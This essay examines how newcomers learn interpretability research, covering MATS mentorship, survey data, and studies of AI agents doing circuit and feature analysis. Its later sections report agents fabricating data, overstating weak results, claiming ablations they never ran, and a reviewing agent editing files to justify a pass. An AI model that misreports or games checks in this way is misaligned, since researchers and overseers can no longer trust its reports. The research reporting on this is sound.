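Some of Nanda's former fellows now supervise others. One of them, Conmy, works at Anthropic and previously led a team under Nanda at Google DeepMind. He interviews people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda can't take, and they can end up working with him instead. He may pair newcomers with his own fellows who have stayed on for an extension.

Nanda also mentored Joseph Bloom in MATS 5.0. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Bloom heads the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute. He has also mentored at LASR, another research programme, where he worked on a paper about a flaw in SAEs.

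Conmy and Bloom have done the work themselves, unlike the go-betweens in Collins's laser study, so they are better able to teach it. But both had also done substantial work in the field outside MATS. Conmy had written papers before joining, and Bloom maintained TransformerLens. Their careers show that Nanda's stream attracts people who later become mentors, but not how much of their teaching comes from what they learned from him.

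Some of the stream's research is also used in public teaching material. Paul Bogdan, another former fellow, worked with Nanda on the Thought Anchors paper, which is the basis of one of ARENA's newer exercise sets.

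## What new researchers and mentors say supervision taught

Fellows' papers are weak evidence of what their mentors taught them. Fellows' own accounts are more direct evidence, but they come mostly from people who enjoyed the experience, and programmes choose which accounts to publish.

### What fellows credit to their mentors

Turner's page for people who want to join Team Shard has comments from six former fellows. MATS has also published comments from Jay Bailey (winter 2022–23) and Itamar Pres (summer 2023), who both did Nanda's exploration phase, which was then called the training phase. The table sorts the eight comments by what each person gained from their mentors or stream, and some people appear in several rows.

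| What they gained | People (of 8) | In one person's words |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence or encouragement | 5 | "the necessary skills and confidence" |
| Choosing problems and forming ideas | 3 | "valuable areas to focus on" |
| Designing or running experiments | 3 | "design, code, and run experiments efficiently" |
| Contacts or help with a career | 2 | "building my connections" |
| Doubting results | 1 | "sharpening my skepticism" |
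| Changing direction | 1 | "pivot frequently" |
| Working when nobody knows the answer | 1 | "make progress when everyone in the room is uncertain" |
| Writing | 1 | "taught me how to write well" |
| Finding out whether the field suits them | 1 | "test my fit in the field" |

We can't tell from eight hand-picked comments which benefit is most common. Turner uses his six comments to recruit, and comments about encouragement are probably better advertising than a story about a result that turned out to be wrong. Only some of the Team Shard projects, such as early work on steering vectors, were interpretability research.

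Only Pres mentions learning to doubt results, which is still surprising because Nanda's fellows say finding flaws is one of the things he does best. But people may become more skeptical without noticing, just as Nanda finds that they don't notice when they aren't skeptical enough.

Almost a year after the five-week phase, Pres wrote that it had made him both more confident in his intuitions and more skeptical, which he thought was an unusual combination. He particularly valued the critiques of papers, the research walkthroughs and the feedback on his own intuitions. Critiques and walkthroughs can be given to a group. In the following winter's training phase, Nanda did research live in front of about 30 people, and a recording could convey much of that. The feedback on Pres's intuitions is harder to replace, because it depended on what he thought.

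Other comments are too general to classify. Cody Rushing, who went on to work with Redwood Research, told MATS that its mentorship and community had enabled him to "quickly grow as a researcher", which could fit any of the rows above.

### Fellows who got little from a mentor

After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked fellows how much of its value had come from mentorship. Some of the anonymous answers describe supervision that didn't work well:

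- One mentor knew the project only at a high level. The fellow liked the freedom but wanted more involvement, and got enough guidance from another fellow, a research manager and conversations with peers.
- A remote mentor met the fellow for only 20 to 30 minutes a week towards the end, mostly to hear updates. The mentor gave emotional support and introductions but "almost no help" with the project on Slack.
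- A third fellow had two mentors. One wanted the fellow just to write code, which the fellow realised too late, and the other left the direction so open that the fellow was mostly working alone.

At the other extreme, a fellow whose mentor gave good advice about research directions wrote that they "would have done waaaaay less valuable research" alone. The fellow also learned a lot of machine learning engineering, but from the mentor's collaborator.

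The first two of the poorly served fellows found help elsewhere, so a programme can partly make up for an absent mentor. Such help matters because meetings with mentors are short. *What I like about MATS and research management*, by a MATS research manager, says that mentors and fellows by default meet for 30 minutes a week and discuss only the research. In winter 2023–24 the median fellow reported communicating with their mentor for two hours a week, which may include messages as well as meetings.

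Fellows don't always ask for more supervision. MATS has found that some hide problems from their mentors, because mentors also help decide who may stay for the extension.

*Fellowship experience* (2025) describes a similar pattern. Its author spent three months in Oxford working on automated interpretability with almost no earlier knowledge of it, having opened Nanda's reading list before starting but never read it. They worked on three projects at once, and by the end they were happy with the state of only one, the resubmission of an older paper. Weekly meetings made the author notice that their contributions were getting weaker. Two friends suggested working on one project at a time, and the author copied a planning method from one of them, who sat at the next desk.

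The post shows that knowing where to find a good guide isn't enough if nobody expects you to have read it. But it is mostly about workload and habits, and the author deliberately left out the research, so it isn't evidence of how well the supervisors taught interpretability.

### People who started alone

The written material seems to work well for getting started. The applicant who found Nanda's application project a natural continuation of ARENA's exercises (*August Recap 2025*, 2025) had decided to move into AI safety only in July 2025, after two years as a data scientist. By the end of the month they had built a study plan from Nanda's posts and 80,000 Hours' career advice.

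Published papers can also supply a question. In *On Learning Mechanistic Interpretability*, an independent learner plans to test whether a circuit found on one prompt also explains the model's behaviour on others that need the same computation. The idea came from a 2025 Anthropic paper whose attribution method gave a satisfactory explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. The question is a good one, close to what Nanda means by extending a paper. The learner is keeping a public lab notebook, where strangers can point out mistakes but nobody has to.

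Deciding when to stop a project seems to be harder alone. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far*, written by someone who works on AI safety but not on interpretability, describes a project that took its author 453 hours over 10 to 12 months. The project led to a workshop paper, but the author thinks the team should have published what it had after the first few months, because the later work didn't improve the results. The author recommends choosing projects of one or two months and having senior researchers or the community approve them first.

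The same author had attended MATS and ARENA but got more from a UK government bounty for evaluations of AI models. Applying took a few hours, and the work took about three weeks. So even someone who recommends structured programmes may get their best result outside them. These accounts can't show how often self-teaching fails, because people who give up after a month rarely write about it.

### What MATS's surveys add

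MATS has surveyed larger groups about mentorship, but the surveys cover all of AI safety, including theory and governance, and the most detailed ones are over two years old. In early and mid-2024, 72 alumni of its first four programmes replied to a survey, a response rate of 46%. Among respondents, 72% considered mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers.

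The gap between mentors and peers is only about seven people. Non-response is a larger problem, because the true share could be anywhere from about 33%, if none of the alumni who didn't reply valued their mentors this highly, to about 87%, if all of them did. MATS also reported that the mentors who provided less value generally had very little time or less mentoring experience.

The next cohort, in winter 2023–24, had 63 fellows, and about half of their final presentations were on interpretability. They rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average. When asked to pick the single most valuable part of the programme, 38% chose mentorship and about 31% chose their peers. Peers had come slightly ahead of mentors among alumni, who could praise both.

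MATS also asked these fellows to rate their own skills at the start and end of the ten weeks. The average gains, in points out of ten, were:

- **Knowledge of the field's research agendas:** 1.93
- **Technical skills:** 1.53
- **Research taste:** 1.35
- **Explaining how their work could reduce risk:** 1.25

The taste scale is unusually concrete. A 3 means the fellow is rarely confident about when to drop a direction, a 5 means they can tell when they are stuck but not where to go next, and an 8 means they can usually find a fruitful direction alone. A gain of 1.35 is therefore a little less than half the distance from 5 to 8. The fellows rated themselves, as ARENA's participants did, so their ratings have the same weaknesses.

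MATS now says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and that the programme has produced more than 215 research publications in four years. *Applying to MATS*, which describes the summer 2026 programme, puts the share of alumni working directly in AI safety or security at about 80%. Among alumni who answered the 2024 survey, the share was already 78%, counting the 29% who were doing independent research. Like the results of Nanda's stream, these figures also reflect selection and the programme's reputation.

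### What fellows struggle with when mentors step back

The extension after the winter 2023–24 programme comes closer to testing what fellows had learned. From April to July 2024, 36 fellows continued their projects while having less frequent contact with their mentors. MATS surveyed 16 of them towards the end and questioned 18 roughly five months after the programme.

About three-quarters of the fellows published their results in some form, including blog posts and code. Equal numbers fell short of, met and exceeded their own goals. They commonly struggled with research methodology and particular details of machine learning, and less with basic programming. In interpretability, people said that the available software and tutorials and Nanda's training phase had prepared them well. The written material had apparently taught them to use the tools but not how to do research.

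Many respondents had to work things out by trial and error. Most saw this as a natural part of research, while others wanted structured resources, technical mentorship or someone to program with. But the samples are small, and MATS warns that the people who replied may not be typical.

One group lost several weeks because nobody had introduced them to an earlier fellow whose research they were extending. A searchable record of past projects, which MATS was considering building, might have worked as well as an introduction.

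### What mentors think newcomers lack

In interviews about the summer and autumn 2022 cohorts, seven current and former MATS mentors described what separated their best fellows from the rest. They often mentioned motivation and social skills. Many fellows became discouraged when their first one or two ideas failed. Others wasted a lot of time trying to solve problems alone, while the most promising ones read something related, emailed a researcher or asked another fellow. Mentors also wanted fellows to explain quickly what they had done and where they were stuck, so that background didn't take up a short meeting.

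The newcomers tended to worry about not being clever enough or not having a doctorate. The interviewer, who had trained in clinical psychology, was surprised by how often mentors mentioned motivation and wondered whether the questions had encouraged it. But mentors brought it up even when the questions were very open.

Most of this advice is easy to write down but hard to follow. A newcomer who has been stuck for three days may put off asking for help because they think one more day will be enough, or because they don't want a well-known researcher to see how little they understand. A supervisor who asks every week what is blocking the project removes both excuses. A research manager can do this too. Ethan Perez, who tried the arrangement as a mentor, said the manager's notes provided "almost all of the value" of his individual check-ins.

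Halfway through the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS had mentors rate the fellows' technical skills and knowledge of the field. Mentors also tended to rate the fellows higher than the fellows rated themselves. If the mentors were right, some of the confidence that fellows gained corrected an underestimate of their own abilities.

### Postdocs and senior students

One study suggests that much of what people credit to supervision may come from colleagues only a few years ahead. In *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development*, Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019) followed 336 doctoral students in the biological sciences. Feldon also led the boot camp study described earlier. The participation of postdocs and senior students in lab discussions predicted whether a student's research skills grew, while how the head of the lab ran and mentored the group was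 not a significant predictor.

According to Wayne State University's *Study finds postdoc mentors have more impact on student development*, students were five times as likely to improve from year to year if postdocs joined in discussions, and 4.5 times as likely if senior students did. If these are ratios of probabilities, at most 20% of students in laboratories without active postdocs could have been improving, since five times 20% is 100%. If they are ratios of odds, which studies of this kind often report, a rise from 50% to 83% would also count as five times.

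Students weren't randomly assigned to laboratories. A laboratory with talkative postdocs may also have more money, better students or a head who encourages discussion, and the head usually hires the postdocs. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't prove that supervisors make no difference. Every student had a supervisor, so the study compares more and less active supervisors and can't show what would happen without one.

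Even so, the result fits what MATS fellows report about their peers. Blaney, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Mentoring Relationships Between Doctoral Students and Postdocs in the Lab Sciences*, note that earlier research on mentoring had concentrated on advisers, so help from other people was easy to miss. In the most detailed of Team Shard's six comments, Alex Infanger describes learning to design experiments and write well from Alex Cloud, who had been a fellow in the previous cohort. Recent beginners may remember which steps were confusing, as ARENA's writers do when they turn their own difficulties into hints.

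A newcomer who can't find a famous mentor should therefore probably look for a group with active members who are slightly more experienced. This is still a guess for interpretability, because biology students learn much of their work at a shared bench, while two interpretability fellows may share only an office.

### Three explanations

Some of the skill can't be written down. One MATS alumnus said the most valuable part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", and another called learning about the field "an osmosis process". LASR Labs is a London programme in which teams of three or four write a paper under a supervisor. In its call for summer 2026, it tells applicants that learning to recognise promising projects "often takes many years".

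But the first alumnus's example of something they had learned this way was their understanding of the transformer, which dozens of tutorials cover. People can learn something from another person even when a good text on it exists. The seven mentors' opinions also differed. One thought there was no good substitute for working closely with someone who understands the problem, while another had learned a great deal by reading a single researcher's entire blog.

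Comments from fellows are a poor way to test this explanation, because people who have acquired a skill they can't describe and people who have learned nothing in particular will both write something vague, such as "I grew as a researcher".

**Newcomers need someone to apply the advice to their own case.** On this view, nearly everything a mentor says could appear in a guide, and much of it already does, but newcomers don't recognise when it applies. This would explain why the Team Shard fellow of 2026 learned in weekly meetings that some experiments could never have worked, and why the 453-hour project went on so long. It would also explain why fellows with absent mentors got by with help from peers and managers, who had less expertise but were available.

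Weekly meetings give researchers early feedback on their choice of a three-month project, but feedback on an hour-long experiment may come days after it ends. If this explanation is right, mentors should be most useful for helping researchers choose projects and decide when to stop them, and an attentive colleague may be enough for everyday experiments.

The finding that busy mentors provided less value fits both of these explanations, because less time with a mentor means less feedback and less chance to absorb what the mentor can't put into words.

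**Supervision mainly brings confidence and contacts.** Confidence or encouragement was the most common benefit in the eight comments. In the 2024 alumni survey, 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS and 54% a mentor or adviser. When MATS asked alumni about their publications, 78% thought theirs possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without the programme, but only 8% said it had made the quality "much higher". This is what you would expect if supervision mostly gets people to start and finish research.

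MATS alumni also reported benefits other than contacts. When asked how the programme had helped them get through hiring rounds, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills and 38% said it had given them credentials employers could recognise. Contacts don't reliably lead to the jobs people want. Most fellows in the 2024 extension hoped to join an established safety organisation, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company's safety work and then did so within five months. Three of the 18 people it questioned were unemployed.

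Gaining confidence and contacts is also partly a way of learning to do research. *Early lessons about independent exploration* (2024), by a machine learning researcher, describes a field as a community that agrees on a small set of important problems and on methods for studying them. If so, newcomers have to learn what people in the field think to learn which problems matter. Papers report this late and incompletely, so newcomers also learn to choose problems by talking with researchers.

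Of the three explanations for why supervision helps, the need for feedback seems to explain the most, especially how people learn to stop and to doubt results. Confidence and contacts probably explain much of why people finish their projects and stay in the field. The case for knowledge that nobody could write down is the weakest, though testimonials would be unlikely to reveal such knowledge.

### How to tell them apart

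An experiment could separate the explanations by giving people different kinds of help and then testing them unaided. A programme could randomly assign applicants who narrowly missed a place to three groups, all of which would get the best guides and exercises. The first group would get nothing else. The second would also get written comments on its work within a day from an anonymous experienced researcher, and the third would get a weekly meeting with a mentor instead of the comments.

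After three months, everyone would work alone to look for flaws planted in several write-ups, such as a probe without a baseline. They would also propose a project and say when they would abandon it. Judges would score the answers without knowing who wrote them.

| What supervision mainly provides | Expected scores when working alone |
|---|---|
| Skill that nobody can write down | The mentored group does best, and anonymous comments help little |
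| Advice applied to the newcomer's own case | Anonymous comments help about as much as a mentor |
| Confidence and contacts | All three groups score about the same, but more of the mentored group are still doing research a year later |

If the anonymous comments worked, the next step would be to publish them and see whether other newcomers learned as much from reading comments on someone else's project. If they did, the knowledge could have been written down, and the guides needed many more worked examples.

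*Biomedical doctoral students' research practices when facing dilemmas* reports randomised experiments on how senior colleagues influence students' judgement. About 300 students read imaginary cases and chose whether to use a bad research practice. When the case included a supervisor who didn't object, 40% chose the bad practice, compared with 29% otherwise. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 26 percentage points. Reading about a postdoc's experience made no clear difference. The experiments measured hypothetical choices about research ethics, not research skill.

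The wide range in that trial shows why such experiments need many participants. Even an experiment as large as MATS's summer 2026 cohort, with 40 people in each of the three groups, would probably fail to detect a benefit of 0.4 standard deviations. To get enough participants, several programmes would have to run the experiment together, or one programme would have to run it over several years.

A smaller step would be to connect the information that programmes already collect. Studies of doctoral training have often asked students to rate their supervision, but *Impact of Ph.D. training* notes that they have seldom linked these ratings to students' performance. In winter 2023–24, MATS had alumni grade a research plan that every fellow wrote halfway through the programme, and the median score was 76 out of 100. If fellows wrote one plan on arrival and another at the end, each on an unfamiliar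 question and without their mentor's help, MATS could see whether the fellows who rated their mentors highest had also improved most.

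## Language models as tutors and as readers of the written material

A newcomer who needs help applying a written guide to their own case can now give a language model the guide and their notes and get an answer in seconds, without having to find a person. Researchers have also begun giving interpretability problems to AI agents, which are language models that can run code and act on the results. An agent has text and tools but no mentor, so its performance is evidence of how much can be learned from written material.

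### How Nanda recommended learning with a model

In his September 2025 guide, Nanda wrote that language models struggled to beat experts but often beat novices. His main advice was to put the relevant material in the model's context, the text it can see while answering. He shared a folder of saved context files for interpretability questions, with a default file for people who don't know what they need. With a survey of techniques or a paper in context, a learner can:

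- **Explain a technique.** The learner describes activation patching, for example, in their own words, asks what is wrong or missing, and revises until the description is right.
- **Request exercises.** The model writes coding exercises in ARENA's format, or questions about how a transformer works.
- **Question a paper.** The learner asks for quotations that support each answer, and checks that they are real.

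Models tend to flatter, so Nanda suggested telling the model that someone else wrote the explanation, such as a friend who would be offended by anything less than brutal honesty. He also recommended asking two models the same question and having one assess the other's answer. A point that both models make independently is less likely to be made up.

He was less optimistic about using these prompts to get criticism of a research argument, writing that they were worth trying but probably wouldn't work. The difference makes sense because the survey correctly describes linear probes, but nobody can determine from it whether a particular probe detects truth.

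Nanda considered it a mistake not to use a language model for research code, but he told learners doing exercises to use one only as a tutor in a browser window and never to copy and paste its code. He also recommended rewriting key experiments by hand before publication if a model had written most of the code.

Nanda was struck by how much better his fellows were in early 2025 than those six months before, and thought better language models explained a good part of this. But this was a different group of fellows, and he had more practice as a mentor, which could also explain some of the improvement. Better tools can also improve fellows' work without making them more skilled.

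### Whether the help builds skill

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using an unfamiliar Python library. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request, but this group was not significantly faster at the tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code.

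Anthropic, where Tamkin works, published a breakdown by how people had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
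| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the careful users may have been better learners anyway. The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, almost the same as the engineers who had no assistant. So even the better ways of using the assistant seem mostly to have avoided harm rather than added knowledge, at least on a quiz taken minutes later.

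Other trials have found real benefits. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews several:

- Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students a GPT-4 mathematics tutor. Students with the ordinary version did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions produced no detectable loss.
- Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant *raised* unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among people who used it to explain concepts.
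- Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by almost a full standard deviation.

Fan thinks the outcome depends on who does the thinking, but he treats this as a strong candidate, not an established cause. The trials assigned people a tool but could not control how they thought while using it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, also links weaker learning to help that replaces a person's own reasoning.

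*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming site over several years. Among ordinary users, those who showed stronger signs of relying on AI improved more slowly, but this was not true of users on the rosters of two elite contests. People who are already good may be better than beginners at using AI without letting it replace practice.

None of these studies involved people learning interpretability, but they support Nanda's rule against copying code. His explanation exercise also resembles Kumar's trial, in which the person practises and the AI criticises. The debugging result is the most worrying for this field, because a researcher who can't find errors in code will also struggle to tell whether a discovery is real or caused by a bug.

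### Agents that look for features

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents in September 2026, including several of the newest models. Each agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text, and had to find which of 131,072 SAE features in the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT best represented it. The agent wrote test sentences, saw which features they activated, revised them and submitted one feature. Tan and colleagues then scored that feature on text the agent had not seen, and compared it with one that experts had chosen.

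| Measure | Experts' features | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the feature ranks on the concept | 100 | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Separating the concept from similar text | 98.9 | 92.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering the model towards the concept | 57.8 | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) |
| Average of the three | 85.6 | 65.8 (Kimi K3) |

The agents are nearly as good as experts at finding a feature that responds to the right concept, but much worse at finding one that changes the model's behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol did choose a Portuguese feature that steered slightly better than the experts' choice, so the experts' choices are not an upper limit.

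Some experiments were very good. For example, while looking for a feature representing cats, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that scored 32.9 on sentences about cats. It then tested it on "Copycat killer", which scored 44.0, and "Catalytic converter", which scored 24.5. It concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" and rejected it.

The same model submitted a Portuguese feature that had responded more strongly to an English control sentence (4.5) than to the Portuguese original (3.8). The model had designed the right comparison but misread the result. GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake with a feature for clinical symptoms when it dismissed as negligible a score of 70.3 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms.

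### Agents that explain circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 repeat six published circuit analyses, including those of the Mary and John sentence and the three-letter acronyms. They told the agent which components belonged to each circuit and asked it to work out what each component did. The agent could request activation patching, inspect attention and write new prompts, and it made about 14 such requests per component. Its explanations often matched the published ones, though seldom completely.

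Two further checks make it hard to credit this success to good research. Haklay and colleagues gave the same model a fixed set of results and asked it to explain them in one pass, without letting it design any experiments, and it did about as well. They then asked the model about the Mary and John circuit, and it listed the heads and their functions from memory.

Memory can't fully explain the agent's accuracy. When Haklay and colleagues mixed random numbers into the experimental results, accuracy dropped sharply once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture. The agent's explanations were imperfect even for the circuit it could recite. Some of its disagreements with published work also revealed weaknesses in that work. Researchers had labelled one head in a small model a "previous-token head", but in 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

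*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoided the memory problem by using 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. The best agent identified the overall task for 83% of the circuits. On a published addition circuit in the larger Llama-3-8B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of ten components and Gemini 3.1 Pro only one. Gemini often treated a component as a cause of the answer because its activity was correlated with the answer.

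### What a written procedure changed

Khan and colleagues also came closest to testing written guidance. Their system has an agent follow a fixed procedure for each component. The agent observes the component, proposes what it does, and tests the proposal by intervening on the model. If the test fails, the agent proposes something else. They repeated the experiment without the observation stage, and again without the testing stage.

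| Model | Full procedure | No observation | No testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 73% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 57% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 25% | 23% | 24% |

The percentages are the share of circuits whose task the agent identified. Both stages clearly helped Claude and Gemini. The other two models' results changed by one to three circuits, which could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans for testing its ideas, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, so many of those plans produced no evidence.

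In another comparison, on 31 of the circuits, Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, the same material without the procedure. It identified the task equally often, in 77% of cases, but intervened on the model in only 15 of the 31. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it guessed from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

The procedure therefore improved the quality of the evidence more than it improved the final answer. It also had an advantage over any guide written for people, because the software required the agent to attempt each step.

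### Doubting results

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research: ten replications by agents, ten projects by agents on open-ended questions, and ten code repositories by people. More than 90% had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80% had a problem with consistency or with following the stated goal. These figures include the human work, and many of the faults were minor coding errors.

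The agents' conclusions were a more serious problem. One agent replicating the Mary and John analysis found a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance, yet wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. Another evaluated the acronym circuit on only the first 20 examples and did not mention this limit. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same project, describes agents reporting that they had removed components to test a claim when their code showed they had not.

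Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire had described this pattern in 2025 in *You and Your Research Agent*. They reported that agents invented data when a bug blocked them, presented weak results as meaningful and accepted a suspicious 100% accuracy. They attributed this to missing tacit knowledge, such as when to accept a null result or when a result is too good to be true, which they considered impossible to describe precisely in general terms. They expected many of these habits to disappear as models improved. The models that Tan and colleagues tested a year later were far more capable but still misread their own measurements.

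Newcomers have much the same trouble doubting their results, though the causes may differ, since a model's optimism could come from training that rewards finished work. A lack of written advice probably doesn't explain the agents' mistakes, because advice to use controls and distrust exciting results is common in the published literature, and Opus 5 had written exactly the control it needed.

Agents are better at criticising other people's work. Bai and colleagues built a reviewing agent that runs the code and answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions. It caught 67 of the 87 faults human reviewers found, and 51 they had missed. The human reviewers were three of the paper's own authors, so an independent test would be more convincing. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the files it was reviewing to justify a pass.

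Such a reviewer could still be very useful to a newcomer whose mentor doesn't read their code. It took between half an hour and an hour, while a person took 2.2 hours on average. The checklist made reviews easier to compare, but Bai and colleagues noticed, though they didn't measure this, that the agent could find even more faults without the checklist because it looked more widely.

There is much less evidence about whether agents can choose good research questions, because the researchers nearly always supplied the question. In one exception, Goodfire asked an agent to find "interesting" features in a model of DNA, and the agent rediscovered one that the company's researchers had already described in a paper. Goodfire also found agents surprisingly good at proposing follow-up experiments. Neither example shows whether an agent could tell which of ten reasonable projects is worth three months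 of work.

### How to test whether a guide is enough

Developers already write guides for agents. The *Agentic Interpretability Guide* for the software library mlxterp, for instance, describes ready-made workflows that a coding agent can run. But none of the studies above compares agents with and without a published guide. Khan and colleagues varied a procedure built into software, and the other researchers gave all their agents similar instructions.

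Simply removing a well-known guide from an agent's context would not be a fair comparison, because the model has probably read it during training. The test needs a guide to a technique that is newer than the model. It also needs problems whose answers researchers have planted, as in auditing games, where they train a model to have a hidden goal and others try to discover it. Nanda wrote in 2025 that basic agents could already solve such games. The same agent could then attempt each problem under four conditions:

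| What the agent gets | What its score measures |
|---|---|
| The tools and the problem | What it learned in training |
| Also an unrelated text of the same length | Whether extra text helps or distracts by itself |
| The guide instead of the unrelated text | What the guide adds |
| The guide, and comments from an experienced researcher | What supervision adds to the guide |

Judges would score the experiments as well as the answers, since Claude Code often got the right answer without a proper test. Detecting a rise in success from 60% to 75% would take roughly 150 problems per condition. Studying people at that scale would require recruiting a lot of them, but an agent would not need many runs. Unlike a human learner, an agent can also start each attempt with no memory of the last.

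If agents succeeded only with the guide, the guide would contain what they had been missing. It might still not be enough for a person, because an agent starts with knowledge of Python, linear algebra and most of the published literature.
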